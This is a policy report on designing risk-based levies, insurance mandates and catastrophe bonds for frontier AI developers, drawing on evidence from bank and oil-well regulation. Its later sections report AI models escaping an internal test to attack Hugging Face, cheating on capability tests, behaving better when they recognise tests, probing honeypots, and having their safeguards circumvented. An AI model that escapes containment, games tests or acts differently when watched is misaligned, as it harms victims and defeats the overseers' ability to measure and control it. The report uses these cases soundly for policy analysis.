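Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used a 2001 Texas law to study whether firms cause less damage when they can no longer avoid paying for it through bankruptcy. The law required oil and gas producers to back their obligations with a bond or similar cover. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based a producer's premium on its safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

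Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state assigns the renewal months, Boomhower could compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet have them. Among the smallest four-fifths of producers, getting a bond reduced output by about 5 percent.

Many small producers left the industry the year the rule took effect. Boomhower, in the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, estimates that 28 percent of the smallest fifth quit that year, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at about 7 percent. The smallest producers had yearly revenues below about $27,000, so even a modest premium could make them unprofitable. The producers with the worst environmental records left, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production.

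Producers leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 wells a month, but after the change they abandoned about three. Boomhower's closest measures of spills are breaches of water-protection rules and blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably. Breaches per lease fell by about a quarter, with no clear change among large producers. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent.

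These environmental results are weaker evidence than the result for output, because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law. When Boomhower also used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in the share of departing producers that abandoned wells barely changed, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 percent. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so some of that fall may have been at large drillers that the law barely affected. His "after" period for breaches and blowouts also starts in June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before any producer had to comply.

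The figures for abandoned wells are also hard to interpret. The comparison puts producers that quit in the first year without buying a bond in the "before" group, so the later drop may have happened partly because the weakest producers had already left.

In Texas, the bond worked in large part by replacing careless firms with better ones. That prevents harm, but it is not good evidence that a given firm becomes more careful when its premium depends on risk. A regulator should therefore expect some firms to close if a levy works, and should decide in advance who will deal with the hazards they leave behind.

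Even after the law, Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells without an established owner, among more than 150,000 inactive ones (Texas Tribune, 2025). Firms can also sell a liability to someone less able to pay. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises research by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman on wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Five years after a sale, new owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged an idle well than owners who had kept theirs, and small firms were especially unlikely to have done so. Part of the gap may be due to firms' tendency to sell their least valuable wells. Even so, a levy that depends on who owns a hazard gives firms a reason to sell it, unless the seller remains liable.

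### How banks responded to premiums

The clearest response to deposit insurance premiums has been a change in how banks borrow. In April 2011, the FDIC changed its exposure base, and US-chartered banks began to owe premiums on borrowing other than deposits. *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks’ managed liabilities* (Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire, 2013) compared these banks with US branches of foreign banks, nearly all of which did not owe premiums on such borrowing.

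At the time, a bank could borrow overnight from a lender such as a money market fund, leave the money at the Federal Reserve and earn 25 basis points a year on it. JPMorgan Chase's premium was an estimated 8 basis points, about a third of that return. Banks passed most of the cost on by paying lenders less, and short-term rates fell by 5 to 10 basis points. US-chartered banks also repaid some of this borrowing and relied more on domestic deposits, which are less likely to be withdrawn in a panic.

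Foreign banks' branches did the opposite, using money borrowed abroad to take up most of the roughly $600 billion that the Federal Reserve was adding to the banking system through bond purchases. The charge had made funding safer at the banks that paid it, but some of the risky borrowing had moved to banks that did not. Kreicher and colleagues call the effect on global financial stability "at best ambiguous". The bond purchases overlapped with the new charge, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift each caused.

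The 2011 change altered the exposure base, so it cannot show whether a higher risk rating makes a bank more careful. Shoukry notes in *Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard* that very few researchers have studied the relationship between insurance prices and moral hazard. A risky bank facing a higher rate may borrow in ways the premium does not cover, which shrinks its exposure base without reducing its risk. It might even make riskier loans to earn back the cost.

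Researchers have isolated the effect of premiums on banks' day-to-day business. *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage* (2019), for example, uses a kink in the FDIC's rate schedule, and lists earlier studies of how the new assessment base affected reserves, lending and overnight borrowing. None of these outcomes is bank failure, which deposit insurers most want to prevent.

When insured banks fail more often than uninsured ones, it is hard to tell whether insurance made them careless or weak banks were keener to join. Yin and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Wheelock and Wilson that found this pattern among banks inside and outside Kansas's state deposit insurance system. The fuel-tank study largely avoids the problem, because every owner needed cover and the state funds were so cheap that nearly all owners used them where they could. Researchers have also had little variation in FDIC prices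 to study, because the rate ranges were narrow and most banks paid nothing for a decade.

### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers can do some of a safety regulator's work. Trout traces the case in favour to Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which argues that insurers, like regulators, have to estimate harms and judge which safety measures are worthwhile. Supporters point to insurers that have enforced private safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules.

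Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, make a related argument about fuel tanks. Firms may ignore a rule that requires good risk management, and small firms can escape fines for a leak by going bankrupt, but insured firms have to pay their premiums in advance.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, sceptics cite insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. Competition makes some of these failures hard to avoid. If an insurer pays for safety research, its rivals may use the results for free, and if it insists on costly precautions, it may lose customers to a less strict competitor. Insurers can also profit without accidents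 becoming rarer, as long as premiums exceed claims.

Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often. The answer depends on what insurance is compared with. Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect only if firms behave better with it than they would under liability alone, despite moral hazard.

The Michigan study does not test that claim, because it compared risk-based insurance with subsidised flat-rate insurance. It supports the narrower claim that risk-based insurance prevents more accidents than flat-rate insurance. That comparison is more useful to someone designing a compulsory levy, who has already decided that firms must pay and has to choose how. The Texas evidence comes closer to Trout's test, because the alternative there was liability that small producers could escape through bankruptcy. But Texas used bonds, which leave more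 of the cost with the firm than ordinary insurance does, because a surety can normally try to recover what it pays out.

Trout expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophes that harm outsiders. When products are unsafe or losses are small, market pressure already adds to the incentive from liability, so insurers have less to correct. He may be right about where firms most need outside pressure, but the best evidence that insurers can provide it comes from leaks that cost about $125,000 each. He acknowledges that the size, frequency and predictability of losses affect how well insurers provide that pressure.

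### Many firms, frequent losses and visible precautions

The fuel-tank and Texas studies could detect an effect because they covered thousands of similar firms or sites that had accidents often. Before the switch, Michigan had about 26,000 sites and roughly 1,700 leaks a year. A fall of a fifth would mean about 340 fewer leaks a year, while chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 80. In Texas, more than 8,000 producers were active in the years before the bond requirement.

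The same improvement would take centuries of records to detect among nuclear reactors. If 95 reactors each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would be one accident about every 10.5 years on average. Cutting the risk by a fifth would lengthen that gap to about 13 years. Banks fall in between, because there are many of them but they tend to fail together in crises.

Insurers could also price a fuel tank by its age, material and number of walls, all of which an owner can document and an inspector can check. Cyber insurers, by contrast, have difficulty pricing a single firm's risk. Even for fuel tanks, prices varied considerably. In 1997, three insurers charged $1,500, $2,563 and $3,500 for the same type of three-tank system from 1985.

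The insurers could rate a tank before it leaked. Engineers already knew that bare steel corrodes and that a second wall greatly reduces the danger, so an insurer could offer a discount for the precaution itself. A levy on rarer accidents would have to rely even more on this kind of knowledge, because losses would be too infrequent to show when a rating was wrong.

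## What levies, pools and bonds have been proposed for AI developers?

From January 2027, New York will charge the largest AI developers for the cost of regulating them, regardless of how dangerous their models are. Researchers and insurers have proposed other charges that would depend at least partly on risk.

| Scheme | Who pays | Exposure base | Risk rating | When the money is due | Where it goes |
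|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | Computing power, model size and AI revenue | The same formula | After a catastrophe that the responsible developer can't pay for | Victims |
| Government indemnity fee | Developers that train models above a size threshold | Computing power used in training | A survey of experts | With each training run | Public programmes, including safety research |
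| Insurance mandate | A few leading developers | Cover of about $2 billion or more | The insurer's own assessment | Regularly, in advance | A specialist insurer, which pays victims |
| Catastrophe bond | Developers that issue one | The sum that investors put at risk | An index of safety practices | Yearly, while the bond runs | Investors, whose own money goes to victims after a catastrophe |
| AI risk bond | Developers that issue one | The sum that investors put at risk | Auditors' ratings and investors' judgment | While the bond runs or when it ends | The same as for a catastrophe bond |
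| New York's assessment | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Pro rata shares of the regulator's costs | None | From January 2027 | The regulator |

Most of the proposals measure a developer's size more precisely than how careful it is. Computing power, revenue and the amount of cover are easy to count, but none of them falls when a developer works more carefully.

### Making competitors pay

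Friedman was a law student when he published his scheme. He modelled it on state guaranty associations, which make other insurers pay the claims of an insurer that fails. If a frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. A formula would set each developer's share based on factors such as its computing power, its revenue from AI products and the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) in its models.

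Suppose a developer causes $125 billion of damage, as much as Hurricane Katrina did, and can pay $45 billion. The other developers owe the remaining $80 billion. A developer with 40 percent of their combined score pays $32 billion, and one with 5 percent pays $4 billion. As with any retrospective premium, victims depend on the other developers being able to pay.

Friedman compares his formula to the FDIC's, but the FDIC multiplies a bank's liabilities by a rate that depends on the bank's condition. Friedman's inputs all measure size, as do computing power and revenue, the two he lists in a shorter account, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. They would make a good exposure base but a poor risk rating, because a developer that doubled its spending on security would owe as much as before. Friedman offers the inputs only as examples, so a regulator could add measures of safety. Without them, a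 developer could lower its levy only by doing less.

Friedman himself warns that a rule covering only models above a fixed number of parameters could soon miss dangerous ones, because new designs may achieve the same capabilities at a smaller size. A levy based on parameter count would undercharge those models for the same reason.

### When the others start to pay

To limit moral hazard, Friedman prefers an exhaustion threshold. The other developers would pay nothing until the responsible one had paid all it could, so that amount would work like a deductible. In the example, the responsible developer loses $45 billion with or without the scheme. The scheme therefore leaves its incentive to be careful unchanged, except that being careful might reduce its share of the bill for another developer's catastrophe.

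The new pressure has to come from competitors. If one developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of that $125 billion accident, a competitor with a 40 percent share would face an expected bill of $32 million a year, and one with a 5 percent share would face $4 million. In the earlier nuclear example, the owner of a single reactor bore about $26,000 a year of the expected cost of an accident there. Because there are so few frontier developers, each would have a much stronger reason than a reactor owner to watch the others.

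Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and share tools that detect and constrain dangerous behaviour by AI systems. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. Developers might also form a mutual insurer that offered basic cover to those meeting minimum standards and more cover to those exceeding them. He thinks some remaining moral hazard could help, because developers that expected a competitor to be reckless would press it harder to act safely. But they would have to be able to see the recklessness, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep their research secret from one another.

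The exhaustion threshold may also bankrupt a developer that the public would rather keep in business. Friedman gives the example of a developer close to a major safety breakthrough, whose staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous owner if it went bankrupt. He therefore considers other triggers: a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, or an official's decision.

These triggers would bring back the moral hazard that exhaustion avoids. With a fixed trigger of $20 billion, the developer in the example would keep $25 billion it would otherwise lose. Friedman suggests treating the others' contributions as a loan, and denying the developer government grants and legal protections. The loan is the better remedy because it makes the developer responsible bear the cost, provided the developer later earns enough to repay. Leaving the trigger to an official seems the riskiest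 choice, because a developer that considered itself indispensable could expect the official to spare it.

The scheme also depends on courts holding developers liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, on the ground that their work is an ultra-hazardous activity. Such a law would make it easier to establish the debts that Friedman wants competitors to share, but it would not by itself give any developer more money to pay them.

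### A fee for each training run

Some disasters could cost more than the whole AI industry can pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers for these disasters and charge them a fee for each training run above a certain size.

He measures size by effective compute, the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. If better algorithms let a developer do the same training with half the calculations, its effective compute would not change. This base would keep up with technical progress better than a raw count of calculations, but a government agency would have to estimate the efficiency factor and continually revise it.

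An agency would also estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each in a regular survey. If they put the chance that a training run of a given size leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $10 million. If they thought a much larger run was ten times as likely to cause such a disaster, its fee would be $100 million.

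Trout criticises the government's old nuclear indemnity fee for giving operators little reason to take care, but his own scheme could have the same defect. One of his sample survey questions is how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a disaster. If fees were based on the answers, careful and careless developers would pay the same for training runs that used equal compute. He also mentions individualised fees, which suggests that the experts would rate each developer separately. The fee can reward care only if they do so, and judging particular companies is harder than judging models of a given size.

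A charge per training run also does not depend on what happens to the model afterwards. A developer that keeps a model for internal research would pay as much as one that sells access to hundreds of millions of people, unless the survey or the individual fee allowed for the difference.

Trout would spend the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, in particular safety research, where the government would add to whatever developers contributed. His matching method, called quadratic finance, gives more to projects with many contributors. The standard formula for a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

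*total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The reasoning is that research that helps all four developers is a public good, which each would otherwise underfund. But so few contributors could easily agree to back one another's favourite projects to draw more government money. Trout acknowledges that the method would need defences against such collusion.

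Because the fees are spent on research, they do not accumulate into a reserve. The scheme would deter risk, but the government would have to pay compensation from its other revenue. Having no reserve may be the right choice for disasters too large for any fund, but taxpayers would bear nearly all of the cost if one happened.

Trout developed the scheme partly as an alternative to a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, under which courts would award punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm correlated with a much larger, uninsurable risk. Trout objects that courts' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than better safeguards. A fee announced in advance is more predictable, but a court would have an actual accident to examine, while the survey's respondents would have to judge disasters that had never happened.

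The indemnity was meant for catastrophes too large for compulsory insurance to cover. For smaller catastrophes, which that insurance would cover, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the developer strictly liable, shielding everyone else in the supply chain from liability and capping total liability. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their activity rather than take more care.

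### Compulsory cover for a few developers

Trout's 2025 proposal develops the insurance layer. By then he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. Policies could not exclude events that insurers usually refuse to cover, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to use an insurer with a high financial-strength rating.

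They could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Large technology companies already own captives, and Trout expects them to insure themselves if the law allows it. A captive's policy, like a coal company's self-bond, would put no outsider's money at risk.

He contrasts this with a mandate that covers many companies and kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million. Several insurers would probably compete for that business, but they would tend to price it cheaply, wait for claims and spend little on understanding catastrophes. A large limit on a few named risks would force an insurer to study those risks before accepting them.

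Insurance would be expensive. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that some might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, compared with $1 million to $10 million at typical cyber insurance rates of 0.05 to 0.5 percent. An insurer charging 8 percent would break even, before expenses, if it paid out the full limit once every 12.5 years, so unless insurers expect catastrophes that often, most of the premium would compensate them for uncertainty.

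Since ordinary insurers would not supply the cover, Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If they did not, the government would require insurance companies to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. He prefers the mutual partly because it would return surpluses to its members and profit from any safety research that made accidents rarer.

A small mutual would be vulnerable to an early loss. If five developers each paid $160 million a year, the mutual would need two and a half years without claims or expenses to save enough for one full loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a more conventional role for mutual pools, in which members keep the routine losses and buy reinsurance for the extreme ones. Trout's mutual would take on only extreme losses, so it would need outside capital, reinsurance or the power to collect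 more money from members after a loss.

He leaves the risk rating to the insurer, and accepts that the insurer may have to rely on rough measures such as the scale of a developer's operations. The insurer could still refuse to cover a developer that lacked particular safeguards. Because the insurance is compulsory, refusal would be a much stronger threat than a higher premium, and the government would need a way to review refusals.

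### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds are a way to raise the capital. Insurers have long used them to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors, who put up the full amount of the cover. A separate company holds this money in safe assets. The investors receive a high yearly payment, called a coupon, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) applies the idea to frontier developers and suggests that regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge set by a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. The index does not exist yet, but it would draw on the work of organisations that already test and audit AI models.

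The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of investors' money a year. It then adds four to six times that amount, because investors charge more for risks they understand poorly, which brings the coupon to 10 to 14 percent. On a $100 million bond, the developer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year to cover an expected loss of $2 million.

That markup would strengthen the incentive to be safe. If a better score on the index led investors to expect a loss of only 1 percent, the same formula would give a coupon of 5 to 7 percent. The developer would save $5 million to $7 million a year for removing $1 million of expected loss. But it would save the same amount if it improved its score without becoming safer.

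AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, and that the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The initial cover would equal at most 0.4 percent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Weak demand for the bonds might be evidence that the danger is greater than developers assume, as the proposal argues, but investors may also stay away because they can't tell what would trigger a loss.

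Defining what triggers a payout is harder for AI than for a hurricane. A court's award of damages would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit without permission, would release the money quickly but might not match the harm done. Using the industry's total losses would avoid arguments over who was responsible but would let a careless developer share the cost with careful ones. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* identifies the lack of an AI-specific trigger as the main gap.

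Hurricane bonds also appeal to investors because storms have little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably lower AI companies' share prices just as it wiped out the bond. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. Friedman's scheme has the same problem without that protection, since developers would owe billions for a competitor's catastrophe just as their own shares were falling.

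AI risk bonds would apply this structure to misbehaviour by today's systems, such as exploiting loopholes in a task or repeatedly giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would write its own trigger, independent auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would decide what return to demand. If a safe investment returns 4 percent, an investor who cares only about the average outcome would want about 6.1 percent from a bond with a 2 percent chance of losing everything, and about 9.5 percent if the chance were 5 percent. More cautious investors would want more. A developer could therefore pay less by making its system safer or by disclosing enough to reassure investors.

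Letting developers write the triggers seems a mistake. Supporters expect investors to demand a higher return when a trigger is weak, and investors may well do that if the wording is vague. But they have no reason to object to a trigger that is almost impossible to meet, because it protects their money. The developer would then get a cheap bond, and victims would get almost nothing. If such bonds were compulsory, the regulator would have to write the trigger.

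### A federal layer on top

Other plans combine private cover with government backing, as American nuclear insurance originally did. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. The plan relies on insurers to turn good safety practices into standards for cover.

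Its pool would handle frequent claims, whereas the nuclear pool pays only when an accident exceeds the private policy. It would therefore gather loss data quickly and could charge each member according to its loss record. But developers would bear little of the cost of one another's catastrophes, so their incentive to prevent them would depend on what the government charged for its reinsurance.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call for a structure closer to the nuclear one. Private insurers and the industry would bear the first losses, and the government would absorb the rest. They argue that a government promise made in advance would stop insurers from suddenly withdrawing cover after a disaster, as they did with terrorism cover after September 2001. The 37 contributors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which could benefit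 from a government backstop, though contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

In return for the promise, the government could demand better security, more disclosure and perhaps premiums, which might pay for programmes to manage disruption caused by AI. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models, for example on whether a model helps people build weapons. Insurers could use these scores, which no private evaluator could produce, to set prices.

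The backstop is a levy only if the government charges a premium for it; otherwise it is a subsidy. Suppose it covered AI losses between $15 billion and $100 billion, and the chance of a loss that used the whole layer were 1 in 1,000 a year. A fair premium for the industry would be $85 million a year. If the government charged nothing, developers would receive that amount as a yearly subsidy, with the largest share going to the most dangerous ones. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism programme as a straight subsidy, and report evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

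*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates a federal backstop as having the greatest capacity for extreme losses but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act without waiting for a reactor accident, but power companies could not build reactors without it, whereas AI developers are already building without a backstop.

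### What New York charges

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

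The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the Act that creates the charge, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. The department divides the office's direct and indirect costs among the large developers "in pro rata shares".

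The section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $20 million a year and there were five large developers, each would pay $4 million under an equal split. If the department based the shares on revenue, a developer with half of the group's revenue would pay $10 million. The office can make rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so it could presumably set the basis for the shares by rule.

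Nothing in the section makes a developer's share of the charge depend on risk. The opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* link collective safety to developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but legislators did not apply that principle to the charge. The total cannot exceed what the regulator spends, which need not reflect the harm a model could do. A developer that needed constant supervision would raise everyone's bill, and if five developers split the total equally, it would pay only a fifth of the extra cost.

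A developer's conduct affects what it pays only if the developer breaks the law. Failing to file a disclosure statement, or to correct a false one, can cost $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty under the Act at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

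The Act could still help in designing a levy. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as a single incident that contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A bond or an insurance mandate could use the same threshold, although Trout's minimum policy of $2 billion would cover only twice the threshold amount of property damage. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent safety audits. Insurers or regulators could use those audits to rate developers if the auditors apply the same tests to each one.

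## What can be measured about a frontier AI developer's risk today?

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a frontier developer's size and its models' capabilities, but much less about how well it contains those models. The best-known incidents of 2026 were containment failures. The table sorts the available measures by the part of expected loss they help estimate: exposure (how much dangerous activity the developer carries out), the probability of an accident, or its severity.

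| Input | What it informs | Who measures it | How often | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Exposure | The developer | Each training run | Only by estimating it |
| Users and revenue | Exposure, and severity if many users depend on one model | The developer and its auditors | Quarterly or yearly | Audited revenue yes, users seldom |
| Dangerous capabilities | Mainly severity | The developer, government institutes and nonprofit testers | With each major model | Partly, if the developer gives access |
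| Safeguards | Probability of misuse | The same groups, and firms that test public models | With each major model | Yes for public models, no for internal ones |
| Security and containment | Probability of theft or escape | The developer, and investigators after an incident | Irregularly | Hardly at all |
| Governance | Probability | Nonprofits that grade developers | About twice a year | Written policies yes, practice seldom |
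| Incident record | Probability, and eventually severity | Victims, developers and investigators | When something goes wrong | Only if someone discloses it |

### Size

The European Union uses size to help decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). That is a tenth of New York's threshold, so a model can count as a systemic risk in Europe and still fall outside New York's law. The Act also presumes a large market impact once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU.

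Outsiders have to estimate a developer's training compute, which the developer knows exactly. Revenue is easier to check because auditors examine the accounts. The number of businesses that rely on a model is probably the most useful of these figures, because it also affects how severe losses would be. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* identifies reliance on a few underlying models as the clearest new problem for insurers, since one fault could cause losses at many companies at once. A fault that cost 10,000 businesses $50,000 each would cause $500 million in losses.

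User numbers and revenue don't reflect what a developer does before it releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more powerful model that was not available to the public. The unreleased model had no customers and earned nothing, so a levy based on users or revenue would have charged nothing for it. Kierans and colleagues cite a warning that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research.

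A better exposure base might be the computing power a developer uses to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without supervision), both inside and outside the company. The developer could easily report this figure, but a regulator would need access to the developer's systems to check it.

### Dangerous capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish capability thresholds, but each company defines its own, and nobody can convert one company's levels into the other's.

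| Level | What a model at that level can do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High, for biology and chemistry | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm | First applied to a product in July 2025 |
| OpenAI's Critical, for cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems | Astra reached it in September 2026 |
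| Anthropic's CB-1 | Give specific help with known chemical or biological weapons, useful even to experts | Claude Opus 5 had reached it by July 2026 |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Help to create new chemical or biological weapons | Claude Opus 5 had not reached it |

OpenAI defines its biology level by whom a model can help, while Anthropic defines its levels by the kind of weapon. A model that could help experts but not novices with a known weapon might be past Anthropic's CB-1 and still below OpenAI's High. A regulator that charged more for each level reached would therefore charge the two developers differently for equally capable models.

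The levels for Opus 5 come from its *System Card* (2026), the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis than before on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may well be a better way to manage risk, but it gives a regulator less to base a levy on.

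OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system. This evidence is fairly strong, although OpenAI gathered it. Few people would dispute that a model with these abilities could do more damage than one without them.

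Companies do not always wait for such evidence before declaring a higher risk level. OpenAI first applied its High level for biology to ChatGPT Agent, as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the company's admission that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the product met the definition. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the level 25 days later. Both early announcements were useful to the public, and neither would have cost OpenAI anything in fees. If a higher declared level meant a higher levy, a developer would have a financial reason to wait for proof, or to define the level so that its models stayed below it.

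Governments also test models, but outsiders can't always see how. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. *AISN #79* reports that the White House has since announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but is not releasing it publicly.

### The same model, three different answers

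METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave the model's horizon as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest.

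The model's measured ability is lower if METR counts cheating as failure than if it counts cheating as success. Neither choice is clearly right for setting a levy, because a model that gets round a test hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, but has shown a different skill that a regulator should care about. The problem is unusually large for this model, which METR found cheated more than any other public model it had assessed.

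Tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got top marks on so many tests that the company had to rely partly on judgment to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low. Once a model gets top marks, a test can't register any further increase in risk, just as the FDIC's scorecard can't register increases past its cut-offs. The FDIC can leave a cut-off in place for years, but a test of frontier models may need replacing within months.

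Models also sometimes behave better when they detect a test, so a good score may overstate how well a model will behave in ordinary use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. It also found evidence that this awareness caused models to misbehave covertly less often.

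This matters for one of OpenAI's most encouraging results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a set of "honeypots", tests that gave a model a hard task and a fake opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. The improvement may be real, since OpenAI had put particular effort into training Astra to stay within its authorised scope. But Astra could also have produced this result by recognising the honeypots. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need at least the model's reasoning records and the freedom to design tests that the developer had not seen.

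### Safeguards

Safeguards affect how likely someone is to misuse a model, and outsiders can test them on any model the public can use. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get past the model's restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra complied with about a fifth as many.

Whether Astra is safer overall also depends on how much damage a successful request could do. If it were ten times as much, the expected damage from each attempt would roughly double, even though Astra refuses far more often. A levy based only on safeguards would have fallen and one based only on capability would have risen. (OpenAI also monitors accounts and uses separate filters, so fewer harmful requests should succeed in practice than the refusal rates suggest.)

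A refusal rate measures how well a model resists a fixed list of tricks, but attackers can invent new ones. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the UK government's AI Security Institute found ways around the model's cyber safeguards "within hours", and these worked on almost any request. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses. The time an expert team needs to find such a method is probably a better measure of protection than the refusal rate, though that time also depends on the team's skill and on how much access the developer gives it.

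Independent testing of refusals is becoming more regular. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) combines five tests into a safety index for 56 models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without added safety filters, because someone trying to misuse one could do the same.

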